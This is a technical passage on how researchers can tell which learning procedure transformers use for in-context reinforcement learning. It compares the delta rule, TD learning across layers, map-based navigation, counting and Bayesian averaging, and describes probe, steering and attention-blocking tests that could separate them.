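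The second factor depends on how certain the model already is. With two arms, a small shift in log-odds changes the probability p of choosing an arm by about p(1 − p) times that shift. The same shift therefore changes the probability about 25 times as much when p is 50 per cent as when it is 99 per cent. Measuring log-odds instead of changed choices avoids this dependence. The third factor is small or negative if the edit favours the wrong tokens.

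Shafran and Geva found that restricting probes to the sensitive directions improved median steering performance by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy at detecting the concept by only 3 per cent. An ordinary probe can therefore miss a direction that steers the model better and detects the concept almost as accurately.

An edit can also disturb other computations that the task needs. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of mistakes on medical questions, reports that 88 per cent of the signal in the steering direction overlapped with computation relevant to the task. Erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. An edit that has both a helpful and a harmful effect can appear to have no effect.

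One failure to steer a network along a probe's direction may be only weak evidence that the network does not use the value. Suppose steering succeeds 30 per cent of the time when the network uses the value and appears to succeed 5 per cent of the time when it does not. A failure then multiplies the odds that the network uses the value by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, which lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 42 per cent. With a method that detects real use 95 per cent of the time and has the same rate of false successes, one failure would lower the probability from 50 per cent to 5 per cent.

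Researchers can estimate how often steering detects a variable the model uses by first testing it on one the model certainly uses, such as the name of the arm it has to choose. Probes decoded Qwen's preferences well, but steering hardly changed them. Without such a test, a result like this may reflect a weakness of the steering method.

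## Other learning procedures that would leave the same traces

A transformer can produce the same values as a fitted reinforcement-learning model without using that model's learning procedure. Researchers have identified several alternative procedures, some through mathematical proofs and some by analyzing the internals of small trained networks. Many of these procedures would produce activations that correlate well with the fitted model's prediction errors.

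### The delta rule as a single sum

Substituting each value of the delta rule, Q ← (1 − α)Q + αr, into the next, from a starting value Q₀, gives the value after n trials:

Qₙ = (1 − α)ⁿQ₀ + Σ α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ rᵢ

The value is a weighted sum of past rewards, and each new trial multiplies the weights of earlier rewards by 1 − α. In the three-trial example, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from the latest reward to the earliest, and the value is 0.625.

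Attention computes sums of this kind. An attention head scores each earlier token, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. If the score falls by a fixed amount for each trial further back, the weights shrink by a fixed factor, as they do in the delta rule. Softmax weights must add up to 1, but the three weights here add up to 0.875. The head could put the remaining 0.125, which is the starting value's weight in the delta rule, on a token at the start of the prompt that carries no reward. Otherwise it would return 0.714. In both cases, the head never computes the values after trials 1 and 2.

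With two arms, a reward loses weight only when the player pulls the same arm again, so an earlier attention head would first have to count the pulls of each arm. This counting takes a few more blocks, but the number of blocks does not grow with the length of the game.

The prediction error is also a weighted sum of rewards. On trial 3 it is r₃ − 0.5r₂ − 0.25r₁ = 1 − 0 − 0.25 = 0.75. A head with these weights would reproduce the fitted errors exactly on every trial, even in a network that never uses an error to update a value.

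### How many updates fit into a network

The number of layers in a transformer also limits trial-by-trial learning, but not the single sum. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, point out that a transformer can update an internal state only as many times as it has layers. A token at layer 10 can read earlier tokens only as they stood after layer 9. If the network computes the value after trial 1 at layer 1, the tokens of trial 2 can use it at layer 2 at the earliest, and those of trial 3 can use the next value at layer 3 at the earliest. When the model writes its choice into the prompt, later tokens can use that choice from the first layer onwards, but the text names only the action and not the value behind it.

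Demircan and colleagues analysed the first 320 observations of each record in the grid task, but Llama has only 80 blocks. A network that made its updates one after another, using one block per update, would run out of blocks after 80 observations. It would probably run out sooner, because a Q-learning update has to look up the old value, find the best next action and subtract, which likely takes several blocks. Llama therefore cannot have copied the agents' learning one observation at a time.

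The limit is looser than the comparison of 320 with 80 suggests, because many updates do not depend on the one just before. A step from square A to square B changes a value at A, and the next step, from B to C, changes a value at B without using the new value at A. If an agent has settled on a path of eight steps, each episode lengthens the chain of dependent updates by about one, so 40 episodes, or 320 observations, need a chain of about 40. An exploring agent that steps back and forth lengthens the chain faster.

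The number of blocks is less of a constraint in the two-step task, which has 30 episodes and so needs at most about 30 updates in sequence. The feature that best matched the prediction errors was in block 34, so trial-by-trial learning would just fit if each update took one block, but not if it took two.

Researchers could also use probes to test a prediction that follows from this limit. In a network that learns trial by trial, the value after the fifth update could appear at block 5, but the value after the thirtieth could not appear before block 30. A network that adds up the rewards in one step would have both values at the same block. Demircan and colleagues report how the correlations change from block to block, but they pool the trials.

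Some update rules escape the limit because a network can combine several updates before it knows the starting value. One step of the delta rule has the form Q ← aQ + b, with a = 1 − α and b = αr. Two steps in a row have the same form:

Q ← a₂a₁Q + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

In the example, the first two trials combine into Q ← 0.25Q + 0.25, and adding the third gives Q ← 0.125Q + 0.625. A network can combine neighbouring trials in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes nine rounds for 320 updates. This also works for the successor representation and for TD learning under a fixed policy. In those cases the multiplier a and the added term b are tables of numbers, so the network has to carry much more information.

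Q-learning does not fit this scheme in general, because it takes the maximum over the next actions. The best action depends on the values at that moment, so no fixed a and b describe the step in advance. Learners with separate rates for good and bad surprises, like those that Hayes and colleagues fitted, can have the same problem when payouts vary in size, because $20 can be a good or a bad surprise depending on the current values. If every reward is 0 or 1, a win is always a good surprise and the rate is known beforehand.

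Fan and colleagues tested the limit on small transformers. In one task, a program of 100 short statements changed three variables, and some statements applied only if a variable had a certain value. A four-layer transformer reached 34 per cent accuracy and an eight-layer one 47 per cent. A modified transformer that gives every layer access to the finished representations of earlier tokens reached 99 per cent. Conditional statements resemble the maximum in Q-learning because their effect depends on a value the network must already have.

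A deep enough transformer can overcome these limits. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) proves that a transformer can imitate any sufficiently smooth step-by-step learner over H turns with a depth that grows at most in proportion to H. This depth is sufficient, but rules like the delta rule need far fewer layers.

### TD learning from layer to layer

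A transformer can also run TD learning with its layers as the steps. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for transformers with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The task is to estimate the value of a state under a fixed policy, given a record of n transitions. A list of numbers φ describes each state, and the estimated value is the weighted sum w·φ. The weights w start at zero, and layer l changes them as follows:

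δⱼ = rⱼ₊₁ + γ w·φⱼ₊₁ − w·φⱼ

w ← w + (α/n) Σ δⱼφⱼ

Because the sum covers every transition in the record, each layer computes all the TD errors with the same weights and then makes a single update from their average. The next layer goes through the whole record again with the new weights.

The three-trial example shows how these errors differ from the fitted ones. It has one state and no future reward, so w is the value of the arm. The learning rate is 0.5 throughout.

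| | Error, trial 1 | Error, trial 2 | Error, trial 3 | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted delta rule | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| First layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Second layer | 0.667 | −0.333 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Third layer | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.583 |

Within a layer, trials 1 and 3 always have the same error, because their rewards are equal and the layer uses the same value for both. With more layers, the value approaches 0.667, the plain average of the rewards.

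A correlation would hardly reveal the difference. In a bandit with one arm, the errors in any layer are the rewards minus a constant, so they correlate with the fitted errors exactly as strongly as the raw rewards do (0.99 in this example). A researcher who searched this network for fitted prediction errors would find them at the token of every outcome and correctly conclude that the network learns from TD errors, but would misidentify how it learns from them.

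The averaged errors that Demircan and colleagues used in the grid task fit this account at least as well as they fit trial-by-trial learning, since each layer also learns from an average over the whole record. But the match is loose, because in the proof the tokens for early transitions can draw on later ones, which a language model's attention does not allow. A version for language models would have to average only over the outcomes up to each token.

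Decoding the errors also would not show which learning rule uses them. Wang and colleagues built a second transformer that runs the residual-gradient method. It computes errors with the same formula but uses them to change the estimate for the next state as well as the current one.

Training can produce the TD version without any instruction to use it. Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer, with the same weights in every layer, to estimate values in 4,000 randomly generated versions of a standard test problem. Over 30 training runs, the learned weights closely matched the ones in the proof. The method did not emerge when every task had the same transitions or the same state descriptions, presumably because a simpler method was then enough.

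Two papers from 2026 bring the theory closer to practice. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, extend the proof to ordinary softmax attention. Their update for the value of a state s is

v(s) ← v(s) + Σ δₖ K(sₖ, s)

where sₖ is the state in which transition k began. The attention weight K is larger for transitions that began in a state similar to s. The errors again have two labels, one for the transition and one for the layer, whereas a cognitive fit supplies one error per trial. Xie and colleagues prove that the estimates converge as layers are added, provided that attention is focused enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, more than 99.5 per cent of the weight has to fall on transitions that began in exactly the same state. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but it is a lot to ask of a language model reading a game in prose.

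Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, move from estimating values to choosing actions. They show that a single block with linear attention can carry out one update of SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that uses the action actually taken next instead of the best one. The prompt contains the current weights, the network returns the updated ones, and an external program uses those to continue playing and collect the next record. Llama's prompt in a bandit game contains no such weights, so the main lesson for language models is that computing a whole batch of TD errors takes very few layers.

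All these networks received columns of numbers in which each state was already paired with its successor. The proofs establish what transformers can do, and Wang and colleagues' training runs show that small ones sometimes learn to do it. Neither shows whether a model trained on text does so.

### A network that navigates by stored experience

In *From Memories to Maps*, Ching Fang and Kanaka Rajan (2025) trained three-layer transformers to find a reward in a 5 by 5 grid or in a branching maze with up to 127 positions, then examined which procedure the networks had learned. Each network received a record of another agent's exploration, with one token per transition, followed by its own current position, and learned to output the best next move. Each position was represented by a random vector that was new in every environment, so the network had to work out the layout from the record.

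In the grid, the network performed almost perfectly after the reward had appeared once in the record. A Q-learning agent trained on the same record until it stopped improving did worse. When the record showed only a roundabout route to the reward, the network took the shortest route in more than 60 per cent of tests, often through squares missing from the record. Ordinary tabular Q-learning has no values for such squares.

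A linear probe nevertheless decoded value from the network's activations in new grids. With a discount factor of 0.8, its average error was as low as 0.04. Fang and Rajan suspected that the probe was decoding position, so they trained another probe on a version of value based on straight-line distance. If the goal is three squares to the right and four up, it is seven moves away but five squares away in a straight line. The true value is 0.8⁷, or 0.21, and the straight-line version is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. The straight-line version misstates future reward because the network cannot move diagonally, but the second probe decoded it more accurately than the first decoded true value.

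Fang and Rajan's grid task is an example of how a decodable value can be a by-product. They could also decode the coordinates of the current square and the angle to the goal, both clearly by the second layer. They propose that the network builds a map from the recorded transitions, computes the angle and moves in that direction. In support of this, blocking second-layer attention to transitions near the network's own square or the goal made it do worse. It did not need the transitions in between, which a network planning a route step by step would have needed.

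In the maze, the network used a different strategy. At all but six positions the best move is back towards the entrance, and the network made that move by default. The tokens for past transitions encoded whether each transition lay on the path from the entrance to the reward. In the last layer, the network needed to read only the transitions involving its current position, and it did worse when those on the path were excluded. Value could be decoded only close to the reward, and with a discount factor of 0.8 the probe accounted for at most 53 per cent of the variation.

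The network retrieves past experience, but the stored tokens hold more than a copy of what happened. The network therefore does more than the look-up model, which stores only the best episode.

The behavioural evidence against value learning is strong, but the evidence from activations is weaker. The two versions of value are identical along a row or column, and Fang and Rajan never changed the decoded value or angle to test whether the move changed accordingly. The network's depth may also have ruled out value learning from the start, because three layers are too few for a long chain of updates. A six-layer network gave similar results in the maze, but Fang and Rajan repeated only some of the analyses on it.

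Llama may not work the same way. Fang and Rajan's network was trained on correct answers in thousands of small worlds, and its grids always had the same shape. Llama had no such training. But a strategy based on direction would be easier for Llama, because its grid prompts already state the coordinates. A probe for straight-line distance would be easy to add to Demircan and colleagues' study. A bandit task has no map to build, so the more plausible alternatives there are ways of summarising rewards.

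### Counting rewards and averaging beliefs

The simplest summary of past pulls on a bandit is the number of pulls of each arm, N, and the total reward from that arm, S. The arm's estimated value is then S/N. A Bayesian learner also uses a prior belief about the arm. If every probability of winning is equally likely under that prior, the expected reward from the next pull is (S + 1)/(N + 2).

Either value can be written as if the learner had used prediction errors. The running average, for instance, obeys Q ← Q + (1/N)(r − Q), which is the delta rule with a learning rate that shrinks as experience grows. In the three-trial example, the values and errors would be:

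| Learner | Values after each trial | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 | 1, −0.5, 0.75 |
| Counting | 1, 0.5, 0.667 | 1, −1, 0.5 |
| Bayesian averaging | 0.667, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, −0.667, 0.5 |

The prediction errors from counting and from Bayesian averaging both correlate with those from the fitted delta rule at about 0.99, though three trials are very few. Changing the order of the rewards separates the learners much better. The delta rule gives a value of 0.125 after the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0.5 after 0, 0, 1, while counting gives 0.333 after either sequence and Bayesian averaging gives 0.4.

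Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, used this idea to test transformers trained on bandit tasks. Earlier theory had suggested that such networks would, under ideal conditions, behave like Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that draws a payout estimate for each arm from the current posterior distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. If the payouts are stable, the method depends on the record only through N and S.

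Chen and colleagues sorted the records by reward, which changes the order but not the counts. In some tasks they also replaced each arm's rewards with its average plus random noise. The standard network's choice probabilities shifted systematically in every test. They then had two modified networks simulate further pulls and rewards. Simulated outcomes contain no new evidence, so a Bayesian learner's probability of choosing an arm should stay the same on average. The networks' choice probabilities drifted in nearly all the tests, even for a network whose rewards in one type of bandit closely tracked those of Thompson sampling.

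Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect very small departures, so failing one does not rule out approximate counting. A network built to ignore order also failed the tests with replaced rewards, so sensitivity to order was not the main cause of the failures.

Sensitivity to the order of rewards isn't specific to learning from prediction errors either, because a Bayesian learner who expects payouts to change will give recent rewards more weight. If the payout drifts in random, normally distributed steps and the rewards have normally distributed noise, the best Bayesian estimate eventually follows the delta rule with a fixed learning rate. The Bayesian and delta-rule learners then have identical values and errors, and differ only in that the Bayesian learner also tracks how uncertain the value is.

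### Interventions that separate the procedures

Behavioural tests can rule out some candidate algorithms. Wu and colleagues recommend testing a network on histories for which the candidates disagree, such as 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1 for the delta rule and counting. They add that the candidate that best matches the network's behaviour may not be the algorithm the network uses. For example, a weighted sum and the delta rule agree on every history, so behavioural tests can't distinguish them.

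Blocking attention, as Fang and Rajan did, can distinguish a network that learns trial by trial from one that adds up the rewards at the moment of choice. In the three-trial example, suppose a researcher stops every token after trial 2 from reading the tokens of trial 1. In the network that learns trial by trial, the value stored at trial 2 already includes the first reward, so the final value is still 0.625. The network that adds up the rewards at the moment of choice loses the term 0.125 × 1 and ends at 0.5. Counting and Bayesian averaging also give 0.5, since only a loss and a win remain. But a network that combines the rewards in stages could also still end at 0.625, because trial 2 might already hold the sum of the first two.

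The trial-specific intervention test, in which a researcher changes one error and follows its effect, helps with that case and with several others.

| Procedure | What should be decodable | Tokens and blocks | Intervention to tell it from trial-by-trial TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-by-trial TD | One error and one updated value per trial | At each outcome; later trials need later blocks | For reference: changing one error changes later values, and the effect fades with further updates |
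| Weighted sum of rewards | A value that favours recent rewards, and the error by subtraction | At the choice, from about the same block on every trial | Change the decoded error or value of an earlier trial; later values stay the same |
| TD from layer to layer | An error for every past transition, revised in each layer | At all past outcomes; states further from the reward gain value in later blocks | Add the same amount to an early and a late error for the same state; the effects are equal |
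| Map or marked memories | Position, direction to the goal, marks on the path to it | At the current position and at stored transitions, once the network has combined them | Patch in another goal location; moves change at once, even from squares with no new outcome |
| Counting | Number of pulls and total reward per arm | At the choice, from about the same block on every trial | Raise the decoded number of pulls but not the total; the value falls |
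| Bayesian averaging | Expected reward and its uncertainty per arm | At the choice, from about the same block on every trial | Raise the uncertainty but not the expected reward; the next outcome changes the value more |
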